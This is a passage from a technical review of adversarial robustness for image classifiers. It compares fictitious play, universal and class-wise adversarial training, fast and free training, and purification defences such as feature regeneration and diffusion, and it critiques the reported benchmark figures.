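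Fictitious play was also about 20 times slower per pass than adversarial training, mostly because of DeepFool rather than the game. In Pérolat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, each round uses 2.56 million image gradients to train the classifier (10,000 weight updates on 256 images each) and another 2 million for the conman's attack. The attack therefore adds about 80% to the computation of ordinary training, whereas seven PGD steps per update add about 700%. The total computation is still large because the learning-rate schedule runs to at least 450,000 updates, or about 2,300 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

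### Why the two groups disagree

The replication differed from the original in several ways that could matter:

| | Pérolat and colleagues | Mummadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new perturbations | Gradient ascent | DeepFool method |
| Passes through the data per perturbation | About 51 | 1 |
| Weight of clean images | Falls to about 12% by round 45 | 75% throughout |
| Test | Accuracy on the latest perturbation | Smallest ε for 75% errors, and accuracy at ε = 20 |

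The figure of 51 passes comes from the paper's list of settings. The main text gives 5,000 updates per round, which would be about 26 passes.

The mixture looks like the most important difference. Training on clean images three-quarters of the time pushes the network less towards resistance, and one pass may be too short for it to learn a new perturbation before the next one arrives. Adversarial training also had the advantage of tuning over 36 combinations of budget and mixture for each group size, while fictitious play had one run. However, Mummadi and colleagues report that their version reached a balance of accuracy and resistance similar to that in the original curves. This is only a rough check, because it compares accuracy under DeepFool at ε = 20 with accuracy on the latest perturbation at ε = 16.

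The other half of the conflict is whether adversarial training fails at large budgets. Mummadi and colleagues did not train at exactly 16, but they trained at 14 and 18. These are their networks with the half-and-half mixture that Pérolat and colleagues used:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| 14 | 71.81% | 61.26 |
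| 18 | 66.61% | 55.78 |

With three other mixtures, the thresholds for these two budgets were between 41.59 and 63.75. Since the search halves its range at each step, it must have tested a budget of about 32 on all eight networks, and the attack must have failed to cause 75% errors each time. A weak attack could explain one or two such failures, but probably not all eight. Adversarial training at these budgets lowers clean accuracy, as Pérolat and colleagues also found, but it does protect the networks.

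Neither the budget nor the mixture therefore explains why the baseline failed, so the remaining candidate is how it was trained. Mummadi and colleagues started from a normally trained ResNet-20, continued with a low learning rate, and used four PGD steps, each half as large as the budget. Pérolat and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues' procedure but don't list the step size. If they kept the original seven steps of 2, the attack could move a pixel value by at most 14, less than half the width of the allowed range of −16 to 16. Many training perturbations would then have been much weaker than the budget allowed. The difference in architecture may also have contributed.

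So the claim that adversarial training fails at ε = 16 is probably not true in general. The evidence against fictitious play is weaker, because it comes from one untuned replication that used a different attack and far more clean data. But the original evidence for the method is also weak, since its main advantage was over a baseline that seems to have gone wrong.

### Random mixtures under a better attack

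Later research on the game has dealt mainly with per-image attacks and tried to restore the random choice that the single-network approximation removes. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that the game it studies has no equilibrium in which both players use a fixed move, and that some mixture of classifiers outperforms any single classifier against an attacker who does not randomise. On CIFAR-10, its mixtures of two networks appeared to be about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network.

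Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that finds nearly the best mixture of a fixed set of L classifiers, with an error that shrinks as √L/√T after T rounds. This avoids the very slow rates possible with fictitious play. But the algorithm needs a nearly perfect attack in every round, and computing one is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. In practice, they used PGD at ε = 8 to train mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one point with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four.

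Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the 15-point gain came from a flaw in the test. The usual attack on a mixture follows the gradient of the average loss. If raising a pixel value fools one network and lowering it fools the other, the two gradients cancel and the attack stays where it is. The mixture then looks perfectly resistant, although moving the value either way would cause an error half the time. Their attack takes the networks one by one, looks for a change that fools that network, and keeps the change only if it does not raise the mixture's average accuracy. Under this attack, the two-network mixtures did worse than a single adversarially trained network across five architectures.

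Meunier and colleagues also tested their mixtures with gradient attacks adapted to the mixture, so their one-point gain may also disappear under a stronger attack. A universal attack on a mixture has the same weakness if it maximises the average loss over the classifiers, as the conman does in exact fictitious play. The improvement from 60% to 35% in the small game also depends on u and v being the only patterns. A real attacker could look for a third that fools both classifiers.

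### Other ways to play

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) explains that players in fictitious play respond to the uniform average of past moves, while players in double oracle respond to the equilibrium of the game restricted to the moves found so far. In the small game, double oracle reaches the even mixture as soon as both classifiers and both patterns have appeared, without the overshooting. It needs at most as many rounds as there are moves, but as the paper's title indicates, that can be a very large number.

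In *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied double oracle to adversarial training combined with a search for network architectures. They faced the same memory problem as Pérolat and colleagues, but deleted weakly dominated networks instead of merging all past networks into one. A stored network is weakly dominated if another option does at least as well against every stored attack and better against at least one.

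Robey and colleagues instead had the attacker maximise the margin between a wrong class and the true one, rather than the loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with ten attack steps in training, the main benefit was stability. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training. With the new objective, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. Stopping PGD training at its best checkpoint gives about the same resistance. The new attack also computes a separate perturbation for every wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

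### An attacker that stops responding

Some recent research instead removes the attacker's replies to save time. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a generator, a network that turns an image into a perturbation in one pass. They train it for ten epochs with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. At the start of each epoch they give the target classifier new random weights, which stay fixed during that epoch, so that the generator cannot specialise in one classifier. They then freeze the generator and use it to perturb the training images of the final network. They call the generator "universal" because it is meant to work against any classifier, but its perturbations differ from image to image.

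On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with the generator and two common ways of varying training images (erasing random patches and mixing several altered copies) compared with PGD training as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min |
| Frozen generator with two augmentations | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min |

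The defence appears to take a third less time and lose 14 fewer points of clean accuracy, but the attack figures are doubtful. PGD with ten steps should do at least as much damage as a single step at the same budget, yet the PGD-trained network was 19 points more accurate under PGD than under the one-step attack. The PGD test was probably too weak or used a smaller budget. The generator accounts for only part of the effect, since the same two augmentations without it gave 33.58% accuracy under PGD. Softened training labels, which assign a little probability to the wrong classes, raised another augmentation's accuracy under the one-step attack from 6.37% to 43.48%. Such a large gain without any adversarial images may mean that the gradients became less useful to the attacker, not that the network became harder to fool.

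Wang, Li and colleagues did not test universal perturbations. Their generator produces far more varied perturbations than a set of ten stored patterns, but once frozen it cannot adapt to the weaknesses that the new classifier develops during training. A universal attack computed against the finished network would show whether the extra variety makes up for this limitation.

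## Can the perturbation and the classifier be trained together at little extra cost?

Universal adversarial training keeps one perturbation throughout training and updates it every time the classifier's weights change. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, though a simplified version adds almost none. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a network trained this way lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy and classified 91.8% of images correctly under universal attack. Results on ImageNet were more mixed. Keeping a separate perturbation for each class further improved resistance on small datasets. The evidence comes mostly from the inventors' own tests, and nobody appears to have retested the original networks with stronger attacks.

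### One perturbation for the whole of training

Shafahi and colleagues (AAAI 2020) avoided computing a new universal perturbation from scratch for every batch. Each weight update changes the classifier only slightly, so a perturbation that was effective before the update should need only a correction afterwards. The same perturbation can also be reused on new images because it is meant to work on all of them.

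Their main algorithm alternates between the classifier and the perturbation. It starts with a blank pattern δ and does the following for each batch:

1. Add δ to every image.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Using the new weights and the same images, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ.
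4. Raise each value of δ by ε if its gradient is positive and lower it by ε if its gradient is negative.
5. Clip δ to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

Leaving out the momentum in the weight update, the two moves are

w ← w − τ × (gradient with respect to w)

δ ← clip(δ + ε × sign(gradient with respect to δ), −ε, ε)

where τ is the learning rate. Each batch needs two gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training and eight in adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

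The simultaneous version computes both gradients together. Finding the gradient for the weights already requires working backwards through the network's layers, and continuing to the pixels takes little extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues expected the order of the two updates to matter little, since the perturbation does not belong to any particular image. The order does affect how current the perturbation is, because the alternating version updates it using the weights that will be used on the next batch, while the simultaneous version uses the weights from one update earlier.

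### A pixel value that moves among −8, 0 and 8

A step in step 4 is as long as the whole budget, so with ε = 8 each value of δ can only be −8, 0 or 8. One value might develop like this:

| Batch | Sign of the average gradient | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | + | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | − | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | − | −8 | −8 |
| 5 | − | −16 | −8 |
| 6 | + | 0 | 0 |

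Two batches whose gradients have the same sign can move a value from one end of the range to the other. How long it stays there depends on how consistently the gradient has that sign across batches. Suppose each batch's gradient is positive with probability p, independently of the others. In the long run, the value spends time at −8, 0 and 8 in the ratio 1 : r : r², where r = p/(1 − p). If p is 0.5, it spends a third of its time at each level. If p is 0.9, it spends 89% of its time at 8, 10% at 0 and 1% at −8. The pattern is therefore at full strength mostly where the gradient has the same sign in many batches.

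Shafahi and colleagues also tried adding a multiple of the gradient itself. This barely changed the loss on the current batch, so the attack used in training was almost useless and the resulting network was relatively vulnerable. Adam worked nearly as well as the sign rule, giving a CIFAR-10 network 94.28% clean accuracy and 91.6% accuracy under universal attack.

### Strong results on CIFAR-10, larger losses on ImageNet

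The CIFAR-10 experiment used a Wide ResNet and 80,000 batches of 128 images, or about 205 passes through the data. The ImageNet experiment used AlexNet with a budget of 10. After training, Shafahi and colleagues computed new universal perturbations against each finished network:

| Network and training | Gradient computations per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
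| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, alternating | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simultaneous | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1 | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, alternating | 2 | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| ImageNet, simultaneous | 1 | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the simultaneous version matched the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack, had clean accuracy six points higher, and needed about an eighth of the computation. However, this faster training gives weaker resistance to per-image attacks. The DeepFool method reduced accuracy less than the gradient attack did, leaving the alternating network with 93.29% accuracy.

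AlexNet lost about seven points of clean accuracy with the alternating method and another 7.5 under attack. The simultaneous method needed half the computation, but its accuracy under attack was nearly 14 points lower than the alternating method's. The gap was larger in top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. Under attack, it was 65.8% with the alternating method and 48.3% with the simultaneous one.

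The ImageNet experiment also included ResNet-101, a much deeper network. Shafahi and colleagues report that its accuracy under attack was 7.23% after ordinary training, and they give 74.43% for the hardened version. Their wording leaves some doubt about whether the second figure was also measured under attack, and they give no separate clean accuracy for the hardened network. If 74.43% is accuracy under attack, the result is remarkable, because an ordinary ResNet-152 in the same paper reached only 76.8% on clean images. The AlexNet results are easier to interpret.

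By the same break-even calculation as for PGD training, the alternating CIFAR-10 network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one when more than about 2% of images are attacked. For AlexNet, the threshold is about 15% with the alternating method and about 25% with the simultaneous one.

### Can the perturbation keep up with the weights?

Mummadi and colleagues, who developed shared adversarial training at about the same time, doubted that an incrementally updated perturbation could keep up with the changing weights, but they didn't test this. If the perturbation lags behind, the network trains against a weak attack and may appear safe only because the perturbation suits earlier weights.

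The alternating network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.7 points under patterns that Shafahi and colleagues computed against the final weights, which suggests that any lag between the perturbation and the weights was small. The perturbation can reverse completely in two batches, which probably helped it keep up. The drop in learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 during training probably helped too, because it made the weights change more slowly towards the end.

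The simultaneous version provides some evidence for the objection. Its pattern is out of date by one weight update, and accuracy under attack was 5.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points lower on AlexNet. The drop is surprisingly large for such a short delay. A fairer comparison would give the simultaneous version twice as many batches, so that both methods used the same computation.

The most direct test is in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021). Metzen was also one of the inventors of shared adversarial training. The three wrote their own version of universal adversarial training and applied it at ε = 20 to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

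They attacked each network with 2,500 PGD steps and searched over seven step sizes and three momentum settings. Some attacks started from random patterns and others from real images, and some used only smooth, low-frequency patterns. A "transfer" attack started from the most harmful pattern found at earlier stages of the network's training. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack from a random start | Transfer attack | Worst of all attacks |
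|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| PGD, per image | 48% | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Universal adversarial training | 46% | 23% | 17% | 17% |
| Meta adversarial training | 48% | 42% | 39% | 39% |

Old patterns did more damage than new ones to the network trained with universal adversarial training, so searches from scratch were missing weaknesses that had existed since earlier in training. This resembles the cycling in the two-pattern game. A test that uses only newly computed patterns can miss such weaknesses.

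Meta adversarial training, the group's own method, is meant to avoid this. It stores 1,000 perturbations with different target classes and step sizes. For each training image, it draws five of them, picks the one with the highest loss and improves it for five steps. It then moves the stored perturbation a quarter of the way towards the improved one. The stored perturbation is therefore a good starting point for the next attack, and the network is trained on a much wider range of attacks. Training took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training.

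Metzen and colleagues conclude that a single, slowly updated perturbation is neither strong nor diverse enough. Their evidence supports this for the version they tested, but that version updated the perturbation more slowly than the original. They moved each value by 2.55 per batch, so a value needed 16 batches to cross the range from −20 to 20, compared with two under Shafahi and colleagues' rule. They used the same step size as in their patch experiments, where they had done little tuning. The dataset and budget were also harder, so we can't conclude from the 17% that the original CIFAR-10 network would fail.

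### One perturbation per class

A universal perturbation can leave some classes almost unaffected. Benz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell in every class except "bird". This fits the earlier finding that a universal perturbation contains features of one dominant class, which need not harm images already in that class. When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to about 10% or less in all ten.

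The imbalance matters in training because a perturbation that rarely fools the network on bird images does little to train it to resist attacks on them. Benz and colleagues therefore store one perturbation per class and add it to the training images of that class. They update the weights and all the perturbations together, using only one gradient computation per batch, as in the simultaneous method.

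The attacker in this training is stronger than a universal attacker, who could be imitated by using the same pattern for every class, and weaker than a per-image one. For a given classifier and budget,

universal risk ≤ class-wise risk ≤ per-image risk

So a classifier that resists every set of class-wise patterns also resists every universal pattern.

The defender can choose the pattern for each image's class during training because the images have labels. An attacker who has to perturb unknown images can't do this, but someone who alters a particular object, such as a stop sign, knows its class. The camera stickers of Li and colleagues relied on the same kind of knowledge. Benz and colleagues' conclusion that class-wise patterns are unusable as attacks in practice is therefore too strong for attacks on a particular object.

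Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues compared class-wise training with their own version of the single-perturbation method. ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and network | Single perturbation: clean | Single perturbation: universal attack | Class-wise: clean | Class-wise: universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
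| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 76.0% | 71.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 80.2% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet-10, WRN-50 | 89.0% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

Class-wise training gave higher accuracy under attack in every row. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement was in birds, cats, deer and dogs, the classes that had been most vulnerable. The five-point advantage on WRN-28-10 shrinks to three points against Shafahi and colleagues' published 91.8%, although the networks and attacks also differed.

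Like the single perturbation, the class-wise patterns are one weight update out of date, yet with them the loss of accuracy under attack on WRN-28-10 fell from 4.6 points to 0.1. This lag alone therefore can't explain the single perturbation's larger loss, and the lack of variety in a single pattern is probably part of the reason.

The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, possibly because each pattern learns from fewer images. A batch of 128 contains about 13 images of each CIFAR-10 class but only one or two of each CIFAR-100 class. On full ImageNet, a given class would appear in only about 23% of batches of 256, and the patterns would contain about 150 million values in total. Benz and colleagues' results for ten ImageNet classes are therefore weak evidence of how class-wise training would work with 1,000.

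The ImageNet-10 test was also fairly mild, since WRN-50 with ordinary training still classified 49.6% of images correctly under attack, compared with 97.6% of clean images. Class-wise training raised accuracy under attack to 90.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* describes a later category-based method that runs the attacker's and defender's updates as parallel processes. On CIFAR-10 and full ImageNet, the method had better accuracy under universal attack than earlier methods and needed less computation to train.

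### From universal to "free" and "fast" training

The simultaneous update also led to a form of per-image training that needs less computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) again used one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbations, but gave every image in a batch its own perturbation. One step is too few for a strong per-image attack, so they trained on the same batch several times in a row. To keep the total computation the same, they made fewer passes through the dataset.

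Training a CIFAR-10 network with eight repeats per batch took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The network's accuracy was 85.96% on clean images and 46.82% under a 20-step per-image attack, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the PGD-trained network. With only two repeats, accuracy under attack was 33.92%.

When a new batch arrives, the free method starts each image from the perturbation made for the image in the same position in the previous batch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason why a pattern made for one image should suit another. They trained networks with a single attack step per image from three starting points. Accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 0% when the step started from a blank pattern, 42.37% from the previous batch's patterns and 44.01% from random ones. Inherited patterns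 apparently helped only because they weren't blank. This criticism does not apply to universal training, because the same pattern is meant to work on the next batch too.

Universal adversarial training resembles the free method more closely than this "fast" method, although the survey by Zhang and colleagues links it to the fast one. Fast training computes the perturbation and the weight update separately, so each batch takes two gradient computations, as in the alternating version of universal training. Fast training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues found that a step of 16 from a random start, which pushes nearly every perturbation value to −8 or 8, again reduced accuracy to 0%.

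A random start does not fully prevent this failure. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the failure still occurs at larger budgets, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found the random start only delayed it from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Some later methods have returned to inherited perturbations. Gui and colleagues describe one that chooses each starting point using perturbations from earlier epochs.

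Universal training showed no sign of the same failure on CIFAR-10, even though it also limits its perturbations to a few values. The test attack could have exposed the failure, because it took smaller steps and could use values between −8, 0 and 8 that never occurred in training.

### The missing retests

Nobody appears to have published a test of a stronger universal attack on the original CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks of Shafahi and colleagues, or on those of Benz and colleagues. Metzen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used a new implementation with a slower perturbation. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* cites both methods but compares its new defence with PGD training and other alternatives instead.

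Universal attacks have since improved. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, patterns made on the vision transformer ViT-B with stochastic PGD changed an average of 40.5% of labels on five older networks, while the paper's new attack changed 54.6%. These figures measure transfer between networks, so they don't show how much more damage a direct attack on a hardened network would do.

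Mathematical proofs can't yet establish how robust these classifiers are. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of only 0.87% for universal adversarial training and 1.51% for the class-wise version. These figures are lower bounds, so they don't show that an attack exists that would reduce accuracy that far.

The class-wise CIFAR-10 result most needs another test. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.8%, a net loss of about ten images out of 10,000. The network may be that resistant, or the attack may have failed to find a harmful pattern. An attack that starts from patterns saved during training, or one that uses no gradients, could help show which explanation is right.

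## Can the perturbation be removed from the image or from the network's features?

Some defences clean the image or the network's internal features, and can undo most of the damage from a universal perturbation if the attacker did not know about the defence. JPEG compression and similar filters often help little even then. Feature regeneration, which repairs the internal features, raised the accuracy of ResNet-152 under universal attack from 27.0% to 76.1%. Attackers who know about the defence can reverse much of this gain. A perturbation designed against both the first dedicated cleaning network and its classifier changed 87% of labels, nearly as many as with no defence. Diffusion purification, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it, resists such attackers better, but later tests found it much less resistant than originally estimated.

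### What simple filters do to a fixed pattern

JPEG compression was an early candidate for removing perturbations because most image collections already use it. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) that compression often reversed much of the damage from small one-step, per-image perturbations but could not undo larger ones.

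JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to fine. It rounds each wave's strength to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is larger for most of the fine waves. Suppose the step is 20 and the perturbation raises a wave's strength by 5. Fine waves are weak in most photographs, so the perturbation might raise one from 3 to 8. Both values round to 0, and the change disappears. A smooth wave can have almost any strength, so rounding removes the change in about three-quarters of images and enlarges it to 20 in the rest, which leaves the average change across images at 5.

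Reducing the colour depth has a similar effect on single pixel values. With 3 bits per colour, a shift of 8 levels moves about a quarter of the values by 32 levels and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average change is again 8. Rounding turns a universal pattern into coarser noise that varies from image to image but has the same average. A network's early layers add up neighbouring values, so they may still respond to that average.

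Guo and colleagues' cropping defence enlarges random crops of 90 by 90 pixels to the full 224 by 224. This magnifies a perturbation about two and a half times and moves it to a different place in each crop. The defence should work better against per-image perturbations than universal ones, because universal patterns still partly work when shifted, as Park and colleagues found.

Total-variation smoothing discards about half of the pixel values at random and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the others. The program looks for an image z that minimises

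(distance from the original on the kept pixels) + 0.03 × (total variation of z)

where total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. This flattens speckle on a plain wall while keeping strong edges. It probably also keeps the larger shapes in a universal pattern. A related method, image quilting, replaces each 5 by 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

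Against per-image attackers who didn't know about the transformation, ResNet-50 classified 40% to 60% of images correctly with cropping and 30% to 40% with smoothing or quilting, compared with 76% on unaltered images. Guo and colleagues then retrained networks on transformed images and attacked the new weights, again without the attacker knowing about the transformation. JPEG and reduced colour depth gave weak protection, while cropping, smoothing and quilting kept accuracy as high as about 50%. However, these three methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to 65.4% with cropping, 66.3% with smoothing and 69.7% with quilting.

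### How filters perform against universal perturbations

*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2020) tested several cleaning methods on universal perturbations with ε = 10. It measured restoration accuracy, which is the accuracy on a set of images, half of them perturbed, divided by the undefended network's accuracy on clean images. This figure is easy to misread because a network that keeps its usual accuracy on clean images but misclassifies every perturbed one still scores 50%.

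| Defence | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 67.0% |
| JPEG compression | 55.4% | 83.0% | 69.3% | 67.0% |
| Pixel deflection | 87.3% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Rectifying network with detector | 95.2% | 96.4% | 69.0% | 83.4% |
| Feature regeneration | 97.6% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

JPEG compression clearly helped GoogLeNet, made no difference to ResNet-152 and harmed CaffeNet, where it probably lowered accuracy on clean images more than it restored accuracy on perturbed ones. Pixel deflection, which moves random pixel values to nearby positions and then smooths the result, worked much better.

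The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that strong compression reduces accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. A defender who does not know which images carry the perturbation has to choose one setting for all of them.

### A cleaning network in front of the classifier

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, presented the first defence designed specifically for universal perturbations. They placed a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, between the image and an existing classifier. It takes in an image and outputs another of the same size. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the rectifying network is trained to make the classifier give a perturbed image the same label that it gave the clean version, so the output doesn't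 have to match the clean image pixel by pixel.

The rectifying network needs to train on many different patterns, and the 2017 attack is too slow to supply hundreds. For each classifier and type of size limit, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 patterns, each of which changed at least 80% of labels, and kept five for testing. They used the other 20 to make synthetic patterns. Starting from a blank pattern, they repeatedly added a small random amount of a randomly chosen real pattern until the largest change reached the budget. They kept the result if its overall length was similar to that of the real patterns. This brought the training set to 250 patterns. The synthetic patterns usually fooled the classifier less often than the real ones, but they sped up training and improved the result.

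Cleaning an unperturbed image can lower accuracy by one or two percent, so Akhtar and colleagues added a detector. The detector subtracts the rectifying network's output from its input to find what the network removed. It splits this difference into frequencies, as JPEG does, and passes their strengths to a simple classifier that decides whether the image was perturbed. If so, the main classifier receives the cleaned image. Otherwise, it receives the original.

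The headline success rate of 97.5% is the combined system's accuracy on a half-perturbed test set, divided by the undefended network's clean accuracy. If clean images lose nothing, then

accuracy under universal attack = (2 × success rate − 1) × clean accuracy

A rate of 97.5% therefore means that the classifier keeps about 95% of its clean accuracy on perturbed images. GoogLeNet's clean accuracy is 68.6%, so its accuracy on perturbed images is about 65%.

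The 97.5% was also the best of many results, obtained on GoogLeNet with test patterns limited by Euclidean length and training patterns limited to ε = 10. The abstract of the conference version, *Defense Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), gives a maximum of 96.4%. In the preprint, GoogLeNet reached that rate when training and testing both used ε = 10, and VGG-F reached 92.2%. When the test patterns came from a different network than the training patterns, the rate at ε = 10 ranged from 73.8% to 93.5%.

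Borkar and colleagues found that the rectifying network depends heavily on the patterns it was trained on. On CaffeNet, raising the budget from 10 to 15 reduced its restoration accuracy from 93.6% to 60.3%, compared with 54.3% for no defence. By the formula above, that leaves about 12% accuracy on perturbed images. The network also did worse than no defence against two attacks it had not been trained on, with restoration accuracy of 66.0% instead of 67.0% against patterns from a generator network, and 73.2% instead of 81.5% against the singular-vector attack.

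### Repairing the network's features

A cleaning network has to produce a whole image, but a universal perturbation does much of its damage through a limited set of signals inside the classifier. A convolutional network's early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image and respond to features such as edges. Borkar and colleagues point out that the sum of a filter's absolute weights limits how much a perturbation can change its output:

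largest change in output ≤ (sum of absolute weights) × ε

With ε = 10, the output of a filter with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.5 can change by up to 20, while the output of one whose absolute weights add up to 0.4 can change by at most 4. These limits can be used to rank filters by vulnerability without running any attack.

To check the ranking, they removed the perturbation's effect from only the most vulnerable half of the first layer's filters. CaffeNet's accuracy on 1,000 perturbed images rose from 10% to 56%, close to its 58% on clean ones. The experiment requires the clean image for comparison. A real defence doesn't have that image, so it has to estimate the clean signals.

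Feature regeneration removes the perturbation's effects from the classifier's features, using small added networks of four layers each in at most six of the classifier's layers. Each added network takes the outputs of the more vulnerable half of the filters and replaces them with repaired versions. The outputs of the other half and all the original weights stay unchanged. Borkar and colleagues trained the added networks on clean images and on images perturbed with 2,000 synthetic patterns made from 25 real ones. Each synthetic pattern is a random weighted average of real patterns, so it stays within the perturbation budget.

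Feature regeneration raised accuracy under universal attack from 10.9% to 54.2% on CaffeNet, from 24.0% to 65.5% on VGG-16 and from 27.0% to 76.1% on ResNet-152. Together with the restoration accuracies, these figures imply a loss of about two percentage points of clean accuracy on VGG-16 and less than one on the other two networks. The defence also worked well against larger perturbations than those used in training, with a restoration accuracy of 85.4% on CaffeNet at ε = 25. Perturbations generated on other networks were sometimes harder to remove. Under a perturbation from VGG-16, CaffeNet's accuracy was 43.1% without the defence and only 45.7% with it.

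Feature-norm clipping is a simpler way to intervene inside the network. The norm of a list of features is its overall length, and some universal attacks make it unusually large. If v is the list and c the highest norm allowed, clipping replaces v with

v × min(1, c / ‖v‖)

Clipping leaves feature vectors unchanged if their length is at most c and shrinks longer ones to length c. A later version, feature-norm suppression, rescales features at several stages and needs no training. Researchers designed both methods for patches, which concentrate a strong change in one small area. A faint pattern spread over the whole image may never produce a norm large enough to trigger clipping.

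### Adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise step by step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe how a defender can use one to clean images. The defender first mixes the image with noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts at 1 and falls with every step. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The diffusion model needs no examples of attacks, and the classifier does not have to be retrained.

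How well this works depends on the amount of noise. In Lee and Kim's experiments, the noise variance, 1 − a, ranged from 0.012 after 30 steps to 0.606 after 300. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 14 brightness levels after 30 steps and 99 after 300. Noise at the upper end is much larger than a perturbation of 8 levels, but it also hides much of the picture. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they added steps.

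Purification does not usually recover the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), purifying perturbed CIFAR-10 images increased their Euclidean distance to the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any value from about 8 brightness levels to about 81. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that purifiers tend to smooth perturbations in a consistent direction and rarely reverse them.

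Liu and Wei attribute the real protection to compression. When the diffusion model uses the same random noise each time, it maps slightly different versions of an image to almost the same output. On CIFAR-10, the versions' typical distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. A perturbation is therefore about a quarter of its original size when it reaches the classifier, although the image itself has changed considerably.

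### The 2025 comparison

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* compares four of these defences against universal attacks designed to make the classifier output a chosen label. DensePure, the diffusion method in the comparison, purifies each image several times with different random noise and takes a majority vote of the resulting labels.

| Defence | Accuracy under universal attack | Targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
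|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of seven networks) | 12.6% | 79.4% | – |
| Feature regeneration | 46.8% | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
| Feature-norm clipping | 15.0% | 55.9% | −7.3 points |
| Feature-norm suppression | 14.9% | 62.3% | −1.3 points |
| DensePure | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 points |

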